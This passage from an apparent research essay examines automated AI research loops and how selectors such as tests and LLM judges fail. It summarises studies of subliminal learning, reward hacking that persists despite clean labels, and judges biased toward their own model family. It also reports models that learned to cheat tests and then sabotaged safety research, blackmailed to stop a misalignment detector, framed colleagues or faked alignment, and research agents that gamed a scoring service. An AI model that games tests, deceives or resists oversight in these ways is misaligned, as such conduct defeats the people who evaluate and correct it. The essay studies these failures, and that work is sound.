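| A larger follow-up study | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 77% | 81% |
| Training a model for release | 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 4 | 99.9% | 66% |

Three tests are not enough for the last use, because they raise the probability only to 98.3%. But four tests together reject about a third of the good methods. Applying the release standard in every cycle would therefore discard many useful starting points. If a team instead released everything the loop had kept, most of the released methods would not work.

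The same reasoning applies to people's time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends considering the stakes as well as error rates when deciding where people must stay involved. A person might therefore leave the choice of starting points to the system but review every method before release.

How harmful a mistake would be determines how strong the evidence must be, but evidence that strong may be impossible to collect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test with no harmful answers shifts the odds between a risky model and one that does harm half as often. Suppose a team starts with even odds and needs 99 to 1 in favour of the safer model. If the risky model does harm once in 100 answers, 913 independent harmless answers are enough. If it does harm once in 100,000 answers, the team needs about 919,000 to reach the same odds,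 far more than the 100,000 trials Kaur gives as an example of a feasible limit. For the rarer harm, the team would probably need another kind of evidence.

### Judgements inside the data

The same issue arises before anyone has a result to accept. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last examination, seven pathologists decided the slides they could not agree on by majority vote.

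A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which could make regulation too weak, while one who calls them all cancerous will raise false alarms, which could burden industry for no benefit. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would help if borderline growths were equally common at all doses, but most came from the two higher doses, and those slides also showed liver damage that revealed the dose.

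In Douglas's account, values help to decide how much evidence is enough and which errors to risk, but they are never evidence themselves. For example, someone who builds an honesty test may count borderline answers as lies because missing a lie would be worse than a false alarm, but should not count them as honest to make a favourite method score better.

### Can a loop just report probabilities?

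Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's starting point and argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. For example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch cannot serve both the vet and the doctor. If the scientist reports a probability, each of them can apply a suitable threshold.

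Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. This seems fair, since a forecaster can give a 70% chance of rain without first deciding that there is enough evidence for exactly 70%. But Jeffrey admitted other difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. His view also fits poorly with ordinary science, because textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

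Jeffrey's proposal works well for a loop's final results. A team can publish an honesty method and report a 77% probability that it works. A student might then try it on a toy model, while a company might wait for more evidence before using it in a product.

The proposal does not work for decisions within the loop. The next cycle has to build on some method, and the half hour of training that cycle uses can't go to another method. Choosing the method is an action, and Jeffrey agrees that rational action depends on how bad each possible error would be as well as how probable it is. A loop can make the choice less drastic by storing every method and drawing starting points at random, favouring the promising ones. It still needs a rule for how much effort each method gets, and any such rule makes one kind of error less likely by making the other more likely. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example,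 keeps an edit after any improvement in its score, which sets a standard of evidence even if nobody has considered how bad each error would be.

Value judgements in the data cause another difficulty. Suppose a small model tells the truth in 70 of 100 cases, lies in 10 and dodges the question in 20. Its honesty score is 90% if dodging does not count as lying and 70% if it does. Researchers can report both figures and let readers decide. But a discovery loop needs a single ranking of methods, so someone has to choose one rule or decide how much weight to give each.

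### Choosing what to report

Selective reporting can make a useless method look good. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing the final test, a team that runs the loop five times and gets a useless method each time has a 23% chance that at least one will pass. If the team publishes only the methods that pass, readers can allow for this only if they know about the other runs.

Reporting every run removes much of this problem, but Fujimura still had to decide which runs counted. The registered plan left out a pilot run and promised five later ones. After seeing the results of three of those five, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and cancel the fifth. The change probably did little harm, because the pilot had used the same system and Fujimura disclosed the decision. But it shows that a researcher still has considerable freedom to choose which runs count after seeing results, even in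 a study designed to avoid selective reporting.

The agents also had to choose what to emphasise in their papers. In one draft, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned comparisons that had given different results. Another draft reported that satellite data had improved the matching of similar wetlands, although scrambled data had produced improvements just as large. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying such a result but did not apply it. The AI reviewer caught both problems because it had the agents' plans and data as well as the drafts. The agents then revised the papers, and the second now says the study did not establish a benefit from the satellite data.

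## Can the generator still matter when the selector is accurate?

Fujimura's AI reviewer would have had little chance of noticing from the drafts alone that anything was missing. Every selector, even one that measures without error, can act only on what it observes, and the generator determines what the selector doesn't observe.

### What selection leaves unchanged

Suppose that the generator draws variants independently and that the selector uses nothing but a variant's score. For any trait that does not itself enter the score,

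P(trait | score, kept) = P(trait | score, generated).

Selection makes high-scoring variants more common, but among variants with the same score, it keeps those with the trait and those without it at the same rate.

In the honesty loop, suppose two LLMs propose equally effective methods. Among the methods that score 90% for honesty, 30% of the first LLM's also teach the small model to flatter its users, compared with 3% of the second's. A perfect honesty test leaves both figures exactly where they were. A test for flattery would change them, but only if somebody thought of adding one. (In Price's equation, a trait unrelated to the score has no covariance with the number of offspring, so only transmission can make it more or less common.)

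How much the generator matters depends on what the loop produces. If a loop searches for a way to multiply matrices, a program can check nearly everything users need from the result. A set of training examples, a trained model or an agent has many more properties, and some may not show until long after the test.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they named subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes data that has nothing to do with the trait. A "student" model trains on the data and sometimes acquires the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual design:

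1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student trains on the remaining sequences, without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

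The filter is an accurate selector by any ordinary standard because it blocks every word about cats, but the trait can still get through. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers mentioning wolves from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after it was trained on numbers from a copy of itself that favored wolves.

Cloud and colleagues found that for the trait to transfer, the teacher and student had to share a base model, or at least behave very similarly. They also proved that if the two models start with the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher on the measure used to train the trait into the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an intuitive explanation. The teacher's preference shifts its choice of numbers in an arbitrary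 way that depends on its internal structure. A student with the same structure can reproduce the shift by acquiring the preference, but in a student with a different structure, the shift may not correspond to any preference.

Later work suggests that a shared base helps a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia models. They counted how many students favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and measured how much these students' preference had risen.

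| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four figures in the middle column are well above chance. But the strongest transfer between different models often took so much training that it also damaged the student's general language ability.

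Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, these artificial sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the effect. The preference in this case lies in the frequencies across thousands of sequences and cannot be detected in any single sequence, so a filter that judges one sequence at a time cannot remove it. Most loops also score one variant at a time. In OLMo, another model family, the artificial sequences kept only 5% to 36% of the effect, so the order of the numbers must matter more there.

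The effect also depends on how the model is trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues found it using LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves a model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead, although Tang and colleagues found it with full training in a Pythia model. When Nief and colleagues removed Qwen's standard opening instruction before asking about animals, wolves appeared in 12.9% of answers instead of 50.4%.

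Even such a fragile trait can last for several rounds. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested this with chains of ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen to favour owls and had it write 30,000 number sequences. After filtering, they used the sequences to train a fresh copy of the original model, which then wrote the sequences for the next copy. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The trait faded because nothing in the chain selected for owls, but the later losses were slow.

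Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because those teachers produced many usable sequences, so the rates may not be typical. In a fourth chain, the filter stopped the preference, but only because the teacher answered mostly in words instead of the required format, so the filter removed nearly everything.

A better selector, one that tests the student for the trait, could still miss it. In the same experiment, none of the tenth generation's 180 answers mentioned an owl when Qwen's standard opening instruction was left out. Vo and colleagues still found the shift towards the owl-loving teachers in the models' internal activity on every prompt. A tester who happened to leave out the instruction would have concluded that the models didn't have the preference, and the internal measurement was possible only because Vo and colleagues had the original teachers to compare with.

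None of this can happen in AlphaEvolve, because it doesn't train its LLM. It could happen in a loop that trains its LLM on retained results, or in the honesty loop if a method trains the small model on examples written by a related LLM. The traits in these follow-up studies were mostly harmless preferences for animals or trees. The studies show that an unmeasured trait can get past a strict filter, but they don't show how often a harmful trait would.

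### Honest answers with the wrong reasoning

Subliminal learning concerns traits that the filter did not target, but a second experiment used a filter aimed at the behaviour that later increased. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which they counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, 28% of its answers were hacks.

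They then built a training set without hacks. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining hacks. The final set had only 146 examples, so one researcher could inspect many by hand. She removed two or three hacks that the LLM judge had missed.

Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples but left out the instruction to pass the tests by any means. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before, although none of the programs it had learned from contained a hack. When they kept the instruction in the training examples, hacking decreased.

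Azarbal and colleagues blame the reasoning that came before each program, which training reinforced even though the filter judged only the programs. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the model considered building a workaround for the wrong test, then wrote a correct program.

Subliminal learning could partly explain the effect, since the model trained on its own answers. To check, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o also hacked more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training on examples that included the instruction, so the effect does not depend entirely on a shared base model.

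Several commenters on the post suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this test would be valuable. If the increase disappeared, that would confirm that the reasoning was responsible. Until someone runs the test, their explanation is plausible but unproven. They also doubt that this mechanism explains why current frontier models hack. It is still a practical warning for loops that train an LLM on complete records of successful attempts, because the evaluator usually scores only the final result.

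### Judges that resemble the generator

In many loops the selector is an LLM, and its accuracy can depend on which model's output it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs grading other models' answers tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

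Judges may also prefer answers from models in their own family when no answer is simply right or wrong. This bias is hard to measure because those answers may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated bias from quality by having judges from four model families compare the same pairs of answers, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own answers. For each family's answers, the paper compared how often the judge from that family preferred them with how often the three other judges did, counting each tie as half a preference.

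| Family that wrote the answers | Preferred by the related judge | Preferred by the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average. The difference remained after Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human verdicts on some of the same pairs, so better answers are unlikely to explain it. Familiarity probably explains much of it. On average, judges gave each word fragment about twice the probability when the text came from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

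Swapping the order of the two answers changed 55.4% of these judges' verdicts, a larger fault than their preference for related models. But the order effect does not depend on which model wrote the answers, and showing each pair in both orders largely cancels it. Using the same judge more often does not cancel a preference for related models.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that the bias can also pass through training data. Judges favoured models trained on text written by a model related to the judge. The average bias score was 19.3% when the writer was derived from the judge and used the same instructions, 8.9% when the two belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series within one family.

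The filtering formula treats pass rates as properties of the selector alone, but an LLM judge's pass rates also depend on which model generated the proposals. In the earlier example with the better generator, 5% of unsound proposals passed and 82% of what the loop kept was sound. If the generator is related to the judge and 10% of its unsound proposals pass, only 69% of what the loop keeps is sound, although the proposals are no worse. These pass rates are illustrative, but a team that had measured its judge's accuracy on other models' work would not expect the drop. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

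A proof checker belongs to no model family, so this problem is confined to selectors that are LLMs or that an LLM has written.

### When the selected things are agents

Some loops keep agents, or methods for training them. An agent will act in situations that no test included, so its disposition matters, meaning how it would behave across all the situations it might meet. A test shows its behaviour in only a few of them, and many dispositions could produce the same results. For example, a small model with a perfect honesty score may have learned to tell the truth in general, or only about the plain facts that the test covers.

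Human evolution is the standard example. Natural selection tracked how many descendants people left without error. Yet few people try to have as many children as they can, as a commenter on Azarbal and colleagues' post points out. People evolved desires that led to children in the conditions of the time, such as a desire for sex and affection for the young. With contraception, they can satisfy the desire for sex without having children.

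*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 theoretical paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, applied the comparison to machine learning. Training selects a model for how well it does on some objective. If the model comes to pursue an objective of its own, that objective only has to produce good results during training, and it may produce quite different results elsewhere. A generator that can anticipate what the selector will check weakens the selector claim further, because passing is then even less evidence of how the generator behaves when nothing is checking.

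Experiments have since shown that what a model learns from a test can affect its behavior well beyond that test. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models which learned to cheat in a simple testbed also cheated on other coding benchmarks, though less often on harder problems. In a more worrying case, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks whose tests were easy to exploit. The models learned to exploit the tests and then, on unrelated tasks, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

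Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They rewarded the model for passing the tests on 103 coding problems, where the test cases were deliberately wrong so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by copying the expected answers into the code. They then measured its misbehaviour in other settings. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to give the AI a larger role.

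Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat on flawed coding tests, but it did not rise when Jose and Stastny repaired the flaws. This favours the selector claim, because the misbehaviour began with a test that rewarded the wrong thing.

Another result counts against it. Jose and Stastny ran the same training with a short addition to the prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this setting, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had done. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as rarely as models that had never cheated. The tests and rewards had not changed, so what the model learned about itself from earning those rewards apparently depended on whether the prompt described cheating as acceptable. Another team tried to reproduce this and found no benefit from such a prompt, so it may work only in some set-ups.

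Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same view of cheating in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploiting tests as a helpful way to find their weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this view, defending it under direct questioning and in debates, and it rated its own cheating more favourably. A selector that relied on such questions would have passed it. But after the coding training, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had already raised its score on the blackmail test before the coding training, but the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

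### A model in which selection shapes dispositions

Selection can completely determine dispositions under some conditions, which Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe in *Alignment by Socialization*. In their model, all copies of an agent face the same choice in each generation between completing a task and following a rule of conduct that forbids completing it. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document or withhold it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces *m* new copies, and the others produce none.

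Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A copy has the best chance of reward if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does so, the population dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, which is on average the fifth.

A population survives if some of its copies take each action. If a share *f* chooses the task, the population is multiplied by *mf* when the task is rewarded and by *m*(1 − *f*) when conduct is. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

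log *m* + 0.8 log *f* + 0.2 log(1 − *f*).

This is highest where 0.8/*f* = 0.2/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.8. The fastest-growing population therefore takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. Each copy in that population succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is lower than for a copy that always chooses the task.

Brennan and colleagues measure other policies by their growth regret, which is the best possible growth rate minus the policy's own. If *p* is the frequency with which the environment rewards the task, the regret is

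*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)),

which is the KL divergence between the environment's rewards and the population's actions. When there are several kinds of situation, the regret is the average over them, weighted by how often each occurs. With *p* = 0.8 and two new copies for each success (*m* = 2), the figures are as follows.

| Share choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Long-run growth factor per generation | Growth regret |
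|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.193 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 | 0.044 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.79 | 0.429 |
| 100% | 80% | extinct | infinite |

Small differences add up, so after 100 generations a population with a regret of 0.044 is typically only about 1% as large as the best one.

The same principle can produce a firm rule. If people never reward the task in some situation, the best share there is zero, and selection removes every copy that does the task there.

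The environment's frequencies are usually unknown in advance, so Brennan and colleagues also study an agent that learns them by counting which action earned a reward in each kind of situation. They call this socialization when people give the rewards. Later training can undo it. After 100 observations that favoured conduct, the agent needs about 100 exposures to an environment that rewards only the task before it mostly chooses the task, but it has an even chance of breaking the rule at least once within about the first 12.

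The result depends on several assumptions. One is that all copies face the same outcome. If each copy's reward is decided separately, the population grows fastest when every copy takes the likelier action. If the outcome is shared half of the time, it is best to choose the task 88% of the time. A loop that scores each variant by its average over many test cases is closer to the case of separate outcomes, so it would favour variants that always take the likelier action. Another assumption is that unrewarded copies leave no offspring. If copies that break the rule keep at least a fifth of their usual offspring, selection in the 80/20 example again favours always choosing the task.

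The model also assumes that the environment observes every action correctly and that agents cannot manipulate their evaluators, so it leaves out the faults that cause reward hacking. And selection leads agents towards whatever the environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to want.

The selector claim's most important limit is that "disposition" here means how often an agent takes each action in situations that keep recurring. Selection can shape that frequency because it responds to the actions. In a new kind of situation, the counting agent acts on its starting assumption, which in Brennan and colleagues' simulation is an even chance of either action.

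Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks show how differently networks can behave outside the tested range. Two networks trained in the same environment and kept a full record of their experience. One learned to predict which action would earn a reward, and the other learned to repeat its own rewarded actions. In situations where people never rewarded the task, the first network seldom broke the rule against choosing it, and the second never did. The researchers then made the task twice as valuable as it had ever been in training, without changing the rule. The first network broke the rule 9% of the time and the second 69%. Anyone choosing between them by how well they followed the rule in familiar situations would have picked the second.

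## What happened when such loops did alignment research?

A team that runs a loop to find alignment methods can keep whatever does best on its tests, or it can also try to find out why a method works, a choice much like the one between those two networks. *Automation collapse*, a 2024 essay by Geoffrey Irving and others, argues that relying on tests alone saves people less work than it seems to.

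### Can testing replace understanding?

The essay describes three ways of using AI to develop a method for building safe AI systems:

1. People write the overall method, and AI fills in details, such as descriptions of what each part of a neural network responds to. The people are confident that a bad detail cannot make the method unsafe.
2. AI writes the method, and people judge it by test results.
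3. AI writes the method, and people check its reasoning as well as its test results.

(The essay sets aside a fourth, in which people trust AI systems to know when they are right, because it would need more capable systems.)

The second approach seems to need the least human effort, but the essay argues that it reduces to the first. To trust a method because it passed every test, people need a reason to believe that an unsafe method would have failed. They could find that reason by studying the method, but that is the third approach. Otherwise they have to show that the whole arrangement of agents, tools and tests would expose an unsafe result. Such an arrangement is itself a safety method that people designed, with AI supplying the details, which is the first approach.

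*Automation collapse* argues that people should examine such arrangements as carefully as any method written by hand, and explain in advance why known problems will not arise. One known problem is that human judges may make the same mistake however someone words a question, so rewording it would not reveal the error. The paper does not object to the arrangements themselves, which could make research much faster.

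Like the selector claim, this argument implies that the evaluation matters most, but the generator still matters. A team might admit that its tests have flaws but reply that its agents don't search hard enough to find them. It then has to show that this is true of the agents it uses. In the circle-packing experiments, the same evaluator gave sensible scores with a weaker model and absurd ones with a stronger model.

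In the comments on the essay, one commenter asked why the third approach does not fail too. If people accept a method because an AI's argument convinced them, they need a reason to think a bad argument would not have done the same. Another commenter had made a similar point, adding that such arguments may be unlike any that people have judged before. The objection seems right, but while it makes reading arguments as open to doubt as testing, it does not make testing any safer. The third approach still has an advantage if careful readers and tests tend to miss different faults.

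The essay also recommends looking for a less automated version of any scheme that seems to work. For example, instead of having a research agent invent situations that tempt a model to misbehave, a team might train one model to rewrite conversations until another misbehaves. The system then has less freedom, so there is less to analyse. When a commenter asked what "less automation" meant, an author answered that the key was to restrict what the agent can do, and conceded that this might not always be possible.

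### Mistakes that nobody intends

The third approach depends on people judging an AI's reasoning well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* separates "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement errs in a consistent direction.

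Alignment researchers have to decide how much a proxy, such as an honesty test, reveals about what a model will do when a lie could cause serious harm. They also have to combine many results into a single estimate of whether a model is safe. Suppose a team starts with even odds that a model is safe and then reads ten favourable papers, each of which doubles the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, the assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, an unsafe model would produce the same favourable results as a safe one. The odds are then only about 10 to 1, and further papers based on that assumption would barely change them. A team that treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if every paper were otherwise sound.

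The paper predicts that errors will be harder to find in AI-written research than in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share weights and training data will also tend to make the same errors.

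Other sciences correct such errors over time. Physicists gave up the idea of an ether that carries light after experiments failed to support it. But in alignment, a company that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may release it before any experiment reveals the mistake.

How serious the problem is depends on how much alignment research is hard to score. Experiments so far have mostly used problems that come with a score.

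### Learning from a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem of supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisor. They imitated it with two small language models. The weaker one labels training examples, with many mistakes, and the stronger one learns from the labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if the labels had been correct. The score is the performance gap recovered:

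(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, each in its own workspace, and shared their findings and code. After five days, or 800 agent-hours, their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

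Most of the agents' ideas were easy to understand. One method, which scored 0.93, rewarded the student for confident predictions that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Another, which scored 0.75, trained the student only on the half of examples whose labels best fitted patterns in the student's internal representations. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

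The agents could submit predictions to the scoring service as often as they liked, so the test data became part of the selector and the 0.97 is probably too high. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, with the coding result about twice the human one. The second method tested recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding, because it depended on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less reliable for code.

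Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method relied on the untrained model's preferences between answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. This trial shows that a high score on a small model is not enough to expect success on a large one, though a single trial of one method does not show that the agents' ideas fail on large models.

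The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some used patterns in the data to predict the right answers without the teacher. Others repeated runs until one scored well by chance, or used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden answers. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. A limit on submissions helped only when it was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating. They ran the main search on the chat task because the agents had found so many ways to solve the other two tasks without the teacher.

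All of this supports Irving's essay. The search was automatic, but people still had to recognise the cheating and choose new tasks to test how meaningful the score was.

### Ten faults in small models

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten faults that public tests already measure. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests. The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed on each test, then took the geometric mean of these results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 20%.

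Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method against each fault:

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it believes is false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests disguised by a trick | 67% |
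| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

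Each fault also had a held-out test, stored where the agents could not read it. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten faults.

For each fault, the researchers then chose the leading method with the best held-out result for two further checks. They applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted. They also ran audits in which another AI invented new situations to provoke the fault over several turns, and a judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The audits are the cleanest test in the study because nobody had used their results to select methods.

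For deception, the audit results are less impressive than the 82%. In three-turn audits, the untrained model averaged 7.5 and the winning method 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to the safest rating. A method from the middle of the ranking did about as well, at 5.4. The later part of the search apparently raised the score without making the model more honest in new situations, although Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to be sure. For prompt injection, the audit results matched the tests more closely. The rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, and most of that improvement was already present in the middle of the ranking.

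The check for damage to the model's general abilities was also fairly lenient. It rejected a method only if the loss was statistically clear, which took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the faults, including deception. Each drop was small enough to pass, but a drop with all ten methods is unlikely to be chance. The score does not show whether users would prefer a more honest model that follows instructions less well.

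### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented each idea as written, trained three copies of the model with it, and scored them. The agents' best method did better than the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas.

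The human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then revise them. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which also biases it upwards. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen such a result would presumably have tried again, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

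For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were nearly the same. Both used the model's own answers as examples to train it to answer the same way under pressure as it does when asked neutrally. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true, which was meant to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it reads. The loop's advantage here seems to have come from trying and adjusting many versions of an idea that people also had.

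### How much depended on the tests

The strongest evidence for the selector claim comes from runs with fewer tests. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single test and closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection tests, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different tests and together trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved on its own test, but each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on tests that team had not worked on. The agents, the small model and the fault were the same as in the main study, so the narrower selector is the obvious explanation.

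Broader tests need limits too, because a model that refuses every difficult request looks safe in a safety audit. In two week-long runs, 12 agents tried to fix ten safety problems at once in larger models, with audit ratings as the score. The evaluator rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests significantly more often. In the run on GLM-4-32B, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected method scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 made the model refuse too often. Without the refusal rule, the loop would have kept the method that scored 48.0, even though it made the model refuse more harmless requests.

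The results depended on which methods the agents could propose, as well as on the tests. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues kept the evaluation the same and restricted the training methods. When the agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, they closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Allowing one more technique, in which the model also learns from its own predictions, raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

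In the trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it tried more than 50 sets in about 60 hours. With the best set, the early version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is a more encouraging result on a large model than the April trial's, but the early version had already been trained on some alignment data, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

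### Starting points and novelty

Both Anthropic studies tested whether starting agents on different ideas helps, with different results. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. A second team of nine got no directions and soon settled on a few similar ideas. This second team still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers, but clearly less than the team with directions.

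In August, 30 runs in which agents started from a human researcher's idea showed no clear difference from 30 runs without one. Chen and colleagues also compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each. Some teams had no human idea, some had one that all the agents shared, and others had a different one for each of the five agents. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

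The researchers measured variety by sorting methods into eight families and calculating the entropy of the most recent eleven. Entropy is 0 bits if all the methods belong to one family and 3 bits if all eight families are equally common. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten methods from one family and one from another.

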